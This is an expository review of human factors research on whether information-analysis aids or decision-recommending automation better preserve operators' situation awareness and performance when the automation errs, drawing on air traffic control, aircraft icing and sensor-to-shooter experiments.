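# Situation Awareness and Workload under Automation: Information Aids Compared with Automated Decisions

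## What operators need to know and what automation can take over

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and one of its long-standing questions is how much of a job to automate. Pilots, air traffic controllers, anaesthetists and power plant staff are all operators, meaning that they supervise automation and are still responsible for the outcome when it makes a mistake. Automation can help operators in two broad ways. Information automation gathers, filters, combines or displays data and leaves the choice of action to the operator. Decision automation generates options, recommends one, or selects an action. According to a long-standing claim, information automation leaves operators more aware of the situation and therefore better able to cope when the automation errs.

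An air traffic controller with twenty aircraft on her screen has to notice early if two of them will come too close to each other (a conflict), then change the course, speed or altitude of at least one. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study by a National Research Council expert panel of how far to automate this job, reports that people miss rare events, see what they expect to see, struggle to extrapolate complicated flight paths, and run out of working memory. But the panel thought controllers were very good at solving problems when they had accurate information that stayed in view, and sometimes clearly better than the software.

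### Four stages of help

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, supplied the scheme that much of the later research uses. It divides a task into four stages, which roughly follow the steps by which a person gets from seeing something to doing something about it:

- **Information acquisition:** sensing and sorting the raw data. The radar display colours each aircraft by altitude, so the controller can see which ones share a level.
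- **Information analysis:** combining data into an assessment. Software projects the tracks forward and highlights a pair on converging paths.
- **Decision selection:** working out what to do. The software recommends that one of the pair climb to 35,000 feet.
- **Action implementation:** doing it. The software transmits the instruction to the cockpit.

Most familiar aids fit somewhere on this list. Automated diagnoses and fused displays, which merge data from several sensors into one picture, are both forms of information analysis. A simple alarm that draws the eye to an abnormal reading is information acquisition, but a conflict alert based on projected flight paths is analysis. A list of options is decision selection even if the operator makes the final choice. Automatic action covers both decision selection and implementation.

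The line between acquisition and analysis is blurry. The National Research Council's panel put both on a single scale and counted picking out a likely conflict pair as a form of filtering. This matters little, because the controller still has to decide what to do either way. The line between analysis and decision selection matters far more. Some researchers draw it by distinguishing status displays, which show what the situation is ("Two aircraft converging"), from command displays, which show what to do about it ("Climb").

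### Levels within a stage

Designers can automate a stage a little or a lot. The National Research Council used a ten-level scale for decisions and the resulting actions. The scale is given here with the converging pair as the example.

| Level | What the computer does | The converging pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The controller finds a solution and issues it |
| 2 | Lists all the alternatives | She sees every workable climb, descent and turn |
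| 3 | Narrows the list | She sees two or three |
| 4 | Suggests one | She sees "climb to 35,000 feet" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | She presses a key and the instruction goes out |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | It goes out in ten seconds unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | It has gone out, and her screen shows a notice |
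| 8 | Acts, and informs only on request | She finds out if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs only if its program selects this | She may or may not find out |
| 10 | Selects and acts with no regard to the operator | She has no part in it |

At levels 2 to 4, the controller can still speak the instruction over the radio or send it by data link with a single keystroke, so the designer can decide separately whether to automate implementation. At higher levels, manual implementation is no longer an option.

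Information automation also has levels, though they are harder to rank. The panel described six features: filtering, sending each item to the people who need it, transforming data (for example, computing the time until two aircraft meet from their positions, headings and speeds), attaching confidence estimates, checking sensors against each other, and answering the operator's requests. A system that does all six well is at the highest level. An information aid can therefore be highly automated and still leave the whole decision to the controller.

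The stages can mostly be automated independently. A hospital could automate diagnosis fully and leave the choice of treatment to a physician, or a physician could make the diagnosis herself and enter it into a program that recommends treatments. However, software that decides on an action without consulting anyone also has to carry it out. The panel also wanted the level of automation to depend on risk. A high level is acceptable for handing an aircraft over to the next controller, because the consequences are predictable. The panel wanted lower levels of decision automation for instructions to pilots, where the outcome is less certain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may get the instruction wrong.

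To compare many systems at once, researchers often combine stages and levels into one ranking, the degree of automation. All else equal, a system ranks higher if it has a higher level of automation or automates a later stage, and higher still if it does both. The ranking shows which of two systems is more automated, but not by how much.

The ranking also doesn't cover cases where one system has a high level of automation at an early stage and another has a low level at a later stage. A designer with a fixed budget might have to make such a choice, for example between an excellent fused display and a crude list of options. Experiments mostly avoid this comparison and tend to add the later stage to the earlier ones, so "information aid against decision aid" often means an information aid against the same aid plus advice.

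A more basic doubt is whether models built on stages of human information processing describe what operators do in complex systems. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree with him that they may not. The stages are a good way to classify automation, but only evidence can show whether they also predict people's behaviour.

### Aids that sit on the line

Some aids are hard to classify, even in theory, as either information aids or automated decisions. If software highlights two aircraft at the same altitude and only one has free airspace above it, the output is formally a diagnosis, but it almost determines the action. The same is true of a fault message in a plant where the rules allow only one remedy for that fault. Alerts can also work as decisions. When only seconds remain, a flashing pair of aircraft on the screen is in effect an order to act immediately. Decisions can also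 convey information, since a controller who sees the instruction "climb" can infer that there is a conflict, though not which other aircraft is involved.

A diagnosis, such as a warning that two aircraft will lose their required separation, is right or wrong, even if nobody knows which at the time. A recommendation also depends on how someone weighs the drawbacks of each option. Climbing one aircraft burns fuel and turning the other makes it late, so a controller may accept the software's diagnosis and still reject its advice. An operator can therefore disagree with a decision aid without either being wrong, which complicates any experiment that scores operators by how often they follow the advice.

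### Situation awareness

The usual definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley. She describes three levels in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London. Level 1 is perceiving relevant elements of the surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future. For an air traffic controller, level 1 is knowing that an aircraft is at 33,000 feet and heading east. Level 2 is understanding that it is converging with another aircraft at the same altitude. Level 3 is expecting them to be too close in four minutes.

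Operators also need to know the state of the automation itself. Endsley's list of what pilots need to know includes the current flight mode, along with fuel and terrain. An air traffic controller can understand the traffic perfectly and still not know that the conflict software has stopped receiving data from one of its radars.

Researchers have to measure situation awareness indirectly because it is in someone's head. The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Mica Endsley developed. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks questions, then scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 2025) used a test of this kind. Thirty-one people worked in a simulated cockpit, where their jobs included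 switching pumps to keep fuel tanks within limits. The task stopped twelve times in 24 minutes, at unpredictable intervals, and each time they answered eighteen yes-or-no questions, six for each level of awareness. They might be asked whether a certain pump was on (perception), whether the fuel in a tank was rising (comprehension), or whether the tank would fall below its limit in the next thirty seconds (projection).

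Freezing the task to test what operators know is more objective than asking them how aware they felt, but it has several problems. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) notes that freezes interrupt the task, are close to impossible in real operations, and may test memory more than awareness. The memory problem matters a good deal for information aids, because a controller with a good display may not memorise altitudes that she can look up in half a second. She would then score badly when the screen goes blank.

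One way to avoid this problem is to leave the task running and time the answers, as the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) does, so that a controller gets credit for knowing where to look. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the question itself may direct her attention to something she had missed.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is easier to administer. Operators rate themselves after the task, and the usual score is understanding minus the difference between the demand on their attention and the supply of it. People who have missed something generally don't know it, so they can rate their awareness highly even when it is poor. People who did well also tend to rate their awareness as good. Because demand lowers the score, an aid that only reduces demand will raise it even if the operator knows no more about the traffic than before, so a SART score alone can't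 distinguish better awareness from lighter work.

Eye tracking shows where someone looked but not what they took in, and physiological signals in general are still a weak substitute for asking operators questions. Smith and colleagues combined six sensors, including ones for eye tracking and brain activity. When tested on data not used to fit them, their models accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in total awareness scores but none of the variation in comprehension.

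*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a survey of fourteen earlier reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT, but also concerns about its usability. Evidence for most of the other tools was limited. An earlier paper by Salmon et al., *Situation awareness measurement*, looked for a valid and reliable method for military command and control and concluded that none had yet emerged. When a study finds no difference in awareness between two aids, the aids may therefore be equally good, or the test may have been unable to tell them apart.

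### Workload

Workload is the demand a task places on an operator relative to her capacity to meet it. Endsley collects findings that automation does not always reduce workload and can increase it. Pilots reported the same or higher workload in critical phases of flight, switching automation on during a busy period added to the load, and people who only monitored still rated the work as demanding. Automation removes some tasks but adds others, such as programming it and checking on it.

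The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the ratings combine into one score. The score usually covers a whole session, so a frantic minute after a failure can have little effect on the score for an otherwise calm hour. A low score is also ambiguous, because operators may report an easy shift whether they are comfortably in control or have stopped paying attention.

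A secondary task can measure workload without relying on self-report. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) had students monitor a gauge alongside an air-traffic-like task, and also used NASA-TLX. If people put the main task first and give the gauge only their leftover attention, worse gauge monitoring means a heavier main task. Otherwise, it reflects their priorities. Monitoring the gauge is also an extra job that the automation's designers never planned for.

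### Three ways to be imperfect

"The automation failed" can mean quite different things, and the right response differs too.

Errors can begin with the information itself. A faulty altitude reading can put an aircraft at the wrong level on the display, or the software can miss two converging aircraft and fail to highlight them. An information aid offers no protection against these errors unless the controller can still check the raw data or another source. Advice computed from the same faulty reading will also be bad.

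Automation can give wrong advice even when the display is accurate. For example, the software might recommend a climb that resolves a conflict between two aircraft but sends one of them towards a third. The third aircraft is visible on the screen, so the controller can catch the error if she checks the display before accepting the advice.

In a complete breakdown, the automation stops providing help. The National Research Council cites a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control facility with a backhoe as the sort of event no reliability analyst would have predicted. The controller then has to do the whole job by hand, and researchers call the quality of that work return-to-manual performance. Because a complete breakdown is hard to miss, a study that tests only breakdowns provides little evidence about whether operators catch bad advice.

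### The claim and the four outcomes

In 1998, Christopher Wickens, who served on the panel and later co-wrote the four-stage model, distinguished automation that integrates and displays information from automation that carries out actions, ScienceBlog reported. He said the first kind increases the controller's situation awareness. The National Research Council recommended high-level automation of information, but it also supported some decision aids, calling for ones that help controllers resolve conflicts.

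The claim needs to be judged on routine performance, performance when the automation fails, situation awareness and workload, because an aid can improve some of these and worsen others. A reliable recommendation might speed up routine work and reduce workload, yet leave the controller slower to take over (the out-of-the-loop problem) or too ready to follow a wrong cue (automation bias). Awareness also cannot be used as a measure of performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between the two, and an experienced controller may perform well enough out of habit despite having a poor picture of the traffic.

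The claim also has two parts, that information aids preserve operators' awareness and that this awareness is what helps them when things go wrong. If an experiment found faster recovery with an information aid than with automated decisions but no difference in awareness, designers would have a reason to prefer the aid, though preserved awareness would not explain the faster recovery.

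## Why choosing for oneself should preserve awareness

Operators who have watched automation for a long time tend to be slow to notice that it has failed and poor at taking over from it. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, reviewed research on failure detection and described a 1976 analysis that split the response to a failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. NASA teaching slides describe how each part can break down. Operators may fail to notice that something is wrong, they may misunderstand the state of the system because they no longer make the responses themselves, and their manual skills may fade.

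Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could make these problems worse under decision automation than under information automation. The mechanisms lead to different predictions, and some could also cause problems with information aids.

### Working knowledge of the process

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from flight decks. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation fails. But operators learn what they need to know to take over mainly by controlling the process themselves.

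Some of this knowledge is short-lived. An operator running a plant carries a picture of its current state in her head, which Bainbridge calls working storage. It consists mostly of predictions and decisions she has already made, including what she plans to do next, rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly can't do this, so she acts on very little information.

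An air traffic controller who decides for herself to have one of two converging aircraft climb probably knows why she rejected a turn and when she will need to bring the aircraft back down. If she instead approves the software's "climb to 35,000 feet", she may know only that the aircraft is climbing. Approving the software's decisions should therefore impair her understanding and projections more than her perception of altitudes and headings. The loss should matter most when a failure demands immediate action, since a few quiet minutes would let her regain that understanding.

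Other knowledge takes years to acquire. Bainbridge argues that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they learn how a process behaves only through use and feedback. Physical skills also decay. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, the harm builds up over years, and an experiment that tests students after an hour of training would not detect it.

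Most of Bainbridge's argument concerns plants that run themselves, which is a much bigger change than adding a recommendation to a display. She discusses advice in only a few lines, without citing an experiment. She writes that operators who follow advice will react more slowly and in a less integrated way than operators who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking.

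### The generation effect

People remember things better when they produce them themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a typical memory experiment, some people read the pair "hot, cold" while others see "hot, c___" and fill in the second word. Those who fill it in remember it better later. The NASA slides give this effect as a reason operators lose track of a system that acts for them.

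The effect may not carry over from word pairs to air traffic control. The experiments test memory for the item that someone produced, whereas a controller also needs to know about things she didn't produce, such as a third aircraft nearby. If the effect does carry over, controllers who approve recommendations should remember less about earlier decisions and the facts behind them than controllers who choose for themselves. A freeze test such as SAGAT should detect this difference better than SPAM, which lets controllers look things up.

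The effect also applies before decision selection. A controller who works out for herself that two tracks converge has generated the diagnosis, whereas software that highlights the pair does this for her. Bainbridge raises a similar concern about displays. She cites memory research which suggests that people remember data better the more they process its meaning, and she wonders how much operators will learn from a display so clear that they don't have to think. She acknowledges that this is speculation and that such displays help people react quickly. If she is right, an information aid also reduces awareness somewhat, and its advantage over a decision aid is only that it does so less.

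Giving operators something to do is not enough to keep them attentive. One old method was to make them log the readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Watching less

In this literature, complacency means monitoring automation too little, usually because it has worked well so far. The main review of the subject, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It therefore looks more like a way of dividing attention than like laziness. If the conflict software has been right all morning and three pilots are waiting for a reply, a controller has good reason to deal with the pilots first. Complacency should therefore be worse when operators are busy, and experiments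 in which people only watch the automation may not find it.

Even an operator with nothing else to do can miss a failure. Bainbridge cites wartime-era research on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people can't watch a source for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An operator can also look at a display without taking it in. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares operators of automated systems to readers whose minds wander and who therefore understand less of the text.

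An information aid could reduce complacency because operators must look at the situation to make their own choices. But this benefit should be limited to the information those choices depend on. Bainbridge notes that people controlling a plant by hand notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use, but may be as bad as anyone else at noticing changes in the others. Similarly, a controller who chooses her own climbs and turns should stay aware of altitudes and tracks, but she has no particular reason to notice that a radar covering an empty part of the sky has stopped sending data. Information aids can also cause complacency, since a controller with a reliable conflict alert may stop searching for conflicts.

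Operators may learn to be complacent. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces complacency with a computer model of learning. Its summary of earlier experiments lists one remedy, periodically returning control to the operator. If that works, an operator could use decision automation for most of a shift and still monitor it reasonably well.

Some evidence suggests that people do not always rely on the machine more when they are busy. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko, who found that operators let a computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, but overruled it much more often when loads were heavy. Perhaps they trusted the computer less when the stakes rose. Operators' opinion of the machine seems to matter as well as their workload.

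### Following a wrong cue

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong cue, for example by approving a climb towards another aircraft. In an omission error, she misses an event because the automation gave no cue. Researchers had mostly studied automation bias and complacency separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explained both in terms of attention. An operator who doesn't look at the other evidence can't check the cue against it.

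*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* describes an experiment that tried to separate complacency from automation bias. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process. Some had an aid that was right for several trials and then, without warning, either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. A control group never had an aid. While the aid was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and lowered workload. When it disappeared, people took longer and became somewhat less accurate, which the paper attributes to complacency. When it was wrong, accuracy fell much further.

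This fits the idea that a wrong answer does more damage than no answer, because an operator knows she has to do the work when the aid is missing but not when it is wrong. But it complicates the claim that information automation is safer. The paper calls the system a decision aid, yet it helped people with diagnosis, which belongs to information analysis. People can evidently follow a wrong diagnosis too. The argument for information aids has to be that operators follow a wrong diagnosis less often than a wrong recommendation, or that they are more likely to recover afterwards.

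### Checking against the raw data

One reason to expect better recovery is that an operator can often check a diagnosis quickly. Suppose the software highlights two aircraft as a conflict when they are flying level at altitudes 4,000 feet apart. If the display still shows both altitudes, the controller can see the mistake in a second or two. Checking the advice "climb to 35,000 feet" takes longer, because she has to confirm the conflict, look for other traffic near that altitude and consider whether the aircraft can climb fast enough. Even then, she knows only that the advice is safe. To know whether it is the best option, she has to compare the alternatives herself, which the software was meant to do for her.

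Bainbridge thought that an operator might be unable to check a computer's decisions in real time. If a company installs the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do so faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She argued that where operators must monitor the details, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient.

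The raw data are less helpful when the aid misses something. Twenty aircraft make 190 possible pairs, and if the software fails to highlight the one pair in conflict, the controller has no hint about where to look. If the designer has removed the raw data, the controller can't check them at all. Bainbridge warned that operators who are highly practised with computer-generated displays may be in serious trouble if those displays disappear in an emergency. She passed on a suggestion to wire the most important instruments directly and use software displays only for numerical detail.

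When an experiment compares an information aid with the same aid plus a recommendation, both groups have the same raw data on the screen, so access to the data can't by itself explain a difference in awareness. That explanation would also require the operators with the recommendation to look at the data less, or to find that checking it takes too long.

### Why the prediction for workload is less clear

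Advice should spare an operator the work of choosing, but an operator who answers for the outcome also has to check the recommendation. Suppose choosing takes a controller 20 seconds, checking the advice properly takes 15 and glancing at it takes 3. The advice saves her 5 seconds if she checks properly and 17 if she only glances. If the software's reasoning is hard to follow and a proper check takes 25 seconds, a careful controller spends 5 seconds more than if she had chosen for herself. Most of the possible saving comes from not checking properly, which also exposes her to wrong advice. A large drop in workload under a decision aid could therefore mean that operators are not checking its advice properly.

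Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which the system performed worse with computer aiding, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* and found that higher levels of automation reduced perceived workload, at some risk to awareness. But working with automation could take more mental effort than working without it until people learned how to use it, and in some cases using it took more effort than it saved.

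Information aids can also raise or lower workload. Software that computes the time until two aircraft meet saves the controller some mental arithmetic, but adding confidence estimates, predicted tracks and comparisons between sensors gives her more to read. Bainbridge recommended that operators should never have to switch between screens to find the information for one decision, and warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people. Making a decision with a good fused display might be easier than checking an automated decision with a mediocre one. The theory therefore doesn't predict which kind of aid should produce the lower workload.

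### When a recommendation is worth its errors

Even if decision aids make failures worse, they may still be the better choice when failures are rare. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, set out a way to make this kind of comparison when deciding whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting failures. The answer depends on how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones, and how common failures are.

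The numbers in this section's calculations are invented. Suppose a missed fault costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 2 and a correct decision costs nothing. A human monitor misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal shifts, while a machine misses 5% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal shifts. If one shift in a hundred has a fault, the expected cost per shift is about 0.22 for the human and 0.15 for the machine. If only one shift in a thousand has a fault, the expected cost is about 0.04 for the human and 0.10 for the machine, so the human becomes the better choice even though neither's error rates have changed.

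Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different modes of automation, so it can compare an information aid with a decision aid. Suppose the decision aid gains 2 units more than the information aid each time it is right, and loses 38 units more each time it is wrong. If it is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases, its average advantage per case is:

2(1 − *p*) − 38*p* = 2 − 40*p*

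This is positive only when *p* is below 2/(2 + 38), or 5%. Over a hundred cases, the results look like this:

| Error rate | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Net advantage of the decision aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × 2 = 198 | 1 × 38 = 38 | +160 |
| 5% | 95 × 2 = 190 | 5 × 38 = 190 | 0 |
| 10% | 90 × 2 = 180 | 10 × 38 = 380 | −200 |

In general, if the extra gain is *G* and the extra loss is *L*, the decision aid is better when its error rate is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). Reducing the extra loss raises the error rate a designer can accept. If training operators to catch bad advice cut the extra loss from 38 to 19, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 9.5%.

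This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the loss from each error stays the same when the error rate changes. If complacency grows as automation becomes more reliable, each remaining error will do more damage. An aid that errs in 4% of cases and loses 38 units each time has an average advantage of 0.4 units per case. Suppose the designers halve the error rate to 2%, but operators check so much less that each error now loses 98 units. The advantage falls to zero despite the improved reliability. This won't always happen, but because it can, a designer can't measure the loss with an unreliable prototype and assume that the figure will hold for the finished product.

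The error rate is also hard to measure. An aid that is wrong 5% of the time has almost a one in twenty chance of getting through sixty cases without an error, so an error-free trial of that size proves little. A designer whose main concern is to avoid one catastrophic accident could also reasonably reject an aid that does better on average. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss some criteria other than expected value.

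### Rival predictions

Some researchers think the amount of work left to the operator matters more than which stage the designer automates. Endsley and Kiris tested an expert system for a navigation task in 1995 and argued that intermediate levels of automation work best because they keep the operator involved. On this view, a controller who picks from a list of three options should keep most of her awareness, and the sharp loss should come only when the software decides and she just watches. If the important change is instead from automating analysis to automating decision selection, her awareness should already suffer when the software lists the options.

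Research on the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's own actions and their effects, gives this view some support. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that researchers have proposed the loss of this experience as a cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, and links the sense of agency to feelings of responsibility. Letting the operator make the final choice might preserve the sense of agency. But sharing a task can reduce performance. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment with thirty people in which performance was significantly worse when the person and the system generated options together than when either did so alone.

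Decision automation could instead raise awareness by freeing attention. A controller who doesn't have to solve every conflict might look further ahead. Bainbridge reports some evidence for this from flight simulators. Ephrath and Young found that manual control was better for a single control loop, but an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots on autopilot planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but planned more when the emergency was in the aircraft. They suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think about other things.

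Operators may not use their spare attention to understand the situation. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a study by Marquez and Cummings in which an agent followed either a path that the participant had chosen or one that the automation had proposed. Performance was better with the proposed path, but participants' awareness was significantly lower. The argument that automation improves awareness by freeing attention is most plausible for operators who are overloaded to begin with and have something useful to do with the time, because those who are already comfortable may relax instead.

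*Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports results closer to the original claim. Cues through two channels improved the rate of correct answers by about 5 to 6 percent compared with sound alone, while high automation appeared to lower awareness, perhaps because it removed steps where occupants had to decide for themselves. The physiological evidence that automation lowered awareness is weak, because the paper treats narrower eyelid openings under high automation as a sign of slackness, but openings were also narrower with the two-channel cues that improved awareness.

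The case for decision automation is clearest under time pressure, because understanding a situation only helps an operator who has time to act on it. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was workable if a process could safely run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wrote, even the working knowledge of an operator in full control would be useless, and the plant needs a reliable automatic response. Between those extremes, people sometimes have time to carry out a well-practised action but not to choose one. A command may then be the only help they can use, as with the collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend. Information aids should therefore have less of an advantage as the available time shrinks, and at some point decision automation should work better.

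## Experiments on aids that report and aids that recommend

If operators who choose for themselves examine the evidence more closely, a wrong recommendation should do more damage than a wrong report. Three experiments between 1990 and 2007 tested this by giving some people a status display and others a command display for the same task, and making both displays wrong some of the time. The tasks were identifying aircraft, flying in icing conditions and choosing artillery targets.

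### Wrong reports and wrong recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Some saw status information about each aircraft, some saw a recommendation, and some saw both. All three aids helped when they were right. When the aid was wrong, people who had received a recommendation did worse than those who had only status information.

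The group with both displays is the most informative, because its members had the same kind of status information as the status-only group but did worse. The recommendation seems to have changed how they used that information.

But the recommendation may not count as decision automation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes it as advice about a target's identity. In the four-stage scheme, identifying a target is diagnosis, although in air defence the identification nearly determines whether to fire. The experiment may therefore show that a conclusion misleads people more easily than the facts behind it, whichever stage the conclusion belongs to.

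The icing experiment separated diagnosis from action more clearly. Ice on an aircraft's wing can make it stall, and the pilot should then lower the nose and add power. Ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back, can make the tail stall, and the usual recovery is to pull back on the controls and raise the flaps. The right response to one problem can make the other worse. Pilots often have trouble telling which problem they have, because they can't always see the tail. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) analysed survey answers from 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom said they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it.

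In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew twenty simulated landing approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tailplane ice and four with no ice. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking that ice causes, so pilots without an aid still had physical cues. The experiment also varied when the ice appeared, whether the autopilot was on and how familiar the icing condition was.

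The displays were right 70% of the time over twenty approaches. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than unaided pilots when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

The status display still did harm when it was wrong, perhaps because "ice on the tailplane" almost determines what the pilot should do, as with the borderline aids described earlier. The command display did more harm, even though a trained pilot could work out nearly the same information from either one. A pilot who reads "tailplane" has to recall the right response, and in doing so may notice that the shaking doesn't match, whereas a pilot who reads an instruction can follow it without thinking about where the ice is.

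The result for unfamiliar conditions suggests that a status display protects operators only to the extent that they can check it. A pilot who knows how tailplane icing feels has some chance of rejecting a false report of it, but one who has never experienced it has little to compare the report with and is also less able to judge a command.

The research team drew slightly different lessons from the experiment. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. A year later, Bragg and colleagues, who included Sarter, wrote that a command display may be better for an urgent problem such as a stall, even if it is sometimes wrong. They preferred a status display when there was more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. An iced-up aircraft close to the ground fits both cases, because the pilot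 has to act at once and may not survive a mistake. The choice of display then depends on how often the command is wrong and how often pilots would choose wrongly without it.

### Putting the options in order

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested aids ranging from information to a single recommendation. Eighteen participants did a "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which they had to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and choose a friendly unit to attack it. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) later used the same task and described its rules in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*. Their map had three enemy units and six artillery units, giving eighteen possible pairs. Only artillery could attack, and its targets had to be within 20 km. The closest pair had priority, and distance to headquarters settled ties. Participants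 had ten seconds to decide.

The original experiment compared four aids:

| Aid | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Information automation | Possible pairs with the relevant distances, but no preference among them |
| Low decision automation | Every possible pair in order of priority |
| Medium decision automation | The best three pairs |
| High decision automation | The single best pair |

The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time. All four improved accuracy when they were right. The decision aids helped more than the information aid, and they helped most when they gave a single answer. The decision aids also made people's decisions significantly faster.

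At 80% reliability, wrong output hurt accuracy more with the decision aids than with the information aid. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report that accuracy fell drastically with all three decision aids, including the one that only ranked the pairs. The ranked list left every option open and the participant still made the final choice, so the order alone was apparently enough to mislead people.

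This counts against the view, supported by Endsley and Kiris's work, that operators are fairly safe as long as they remain involved in the choice. Participants with the ranked list were formally as free to choose as those with the information aid, but the ten-second limit may have made that freedom less useful. Comparing eighteen pairs takes time, and the top of a ranked list is an obvious place to stop. With a minute to decide, people might have used the ranking as a starting point.

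Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two explanations. An information aid doesn't rate the options, so people still have to judge how good each one is. People with a decision aid may also stop looking for options beyond the ones it offers. Only the first explanation can account for the result with the ranked list, because that list contained every option and its order showed people which were better.

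### Why low reliability removed the difference

Wrong output reduced accuracy more with decision automation than with the information aid, but only at the higher reliability. When the aids were right 60% of the time, wrong output reduced accuracy with the information aid too, and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman no longer found an advantage for it. Accounts of the experiment sometimes omit this result. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo say that the effect was less prominent at 60%, but they also say that wrong output reduced accuracy only with decision automation.

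The finding limits the claim that information aids are better when automation errs, because in this experiment they were better only when errors were uncommon enough for people to have some reason to rely on the automation. A designer with poor sensors can't make the system safe by showing operators the sensor data instead of recommendations.

Complacency could explain part of the pattern. People who find that two in five recommendations are wrong have good reason to check them, so they should follow fewer bad ones, which would reduce the extra harm the decision aids do to performance. But complacency doesn't explain why the information aid began to harm performance, because people should have learned to distrust that aid as well.

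Perhaps distrust is less useful with an information aid. Someone who doubts a recommendation can compare the distances, but someone who doubts the distances has to judge them from the map in a few seconds. The information aid may also have kept some advantage at 60% that the experiment was too small to detect. With eighteen participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two losses were equal.

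Research with air traffic controllers also suggests that information aids can harm performance. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand, but performance got significantly worse when the automation was imperfect. Detecting a conflict is information analysis, so this decline did not depend on anyone following a bad recommendation. Performance also showed a marginal trend towards being worse when the automation tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to raise false alarms, which fits the earlier point that misses are harder to catch.

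How people learn about reliability may also matter. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people sorted shapes into two categories using cues that were sometimes wrong. In the first experiment, each block of trials had high reliability, low reliability or no aid. The second experiment mixed reliabilities at random. Reliability then affected performance less, and the cue's accuracy on each trial affected it more. The cues only suggested a category, so the study doesn't compare information aids with decision aids. But it suggests caution about the 60% result, because operators whose automation varies in reliability from hour to hour may never learn how far to trust it.

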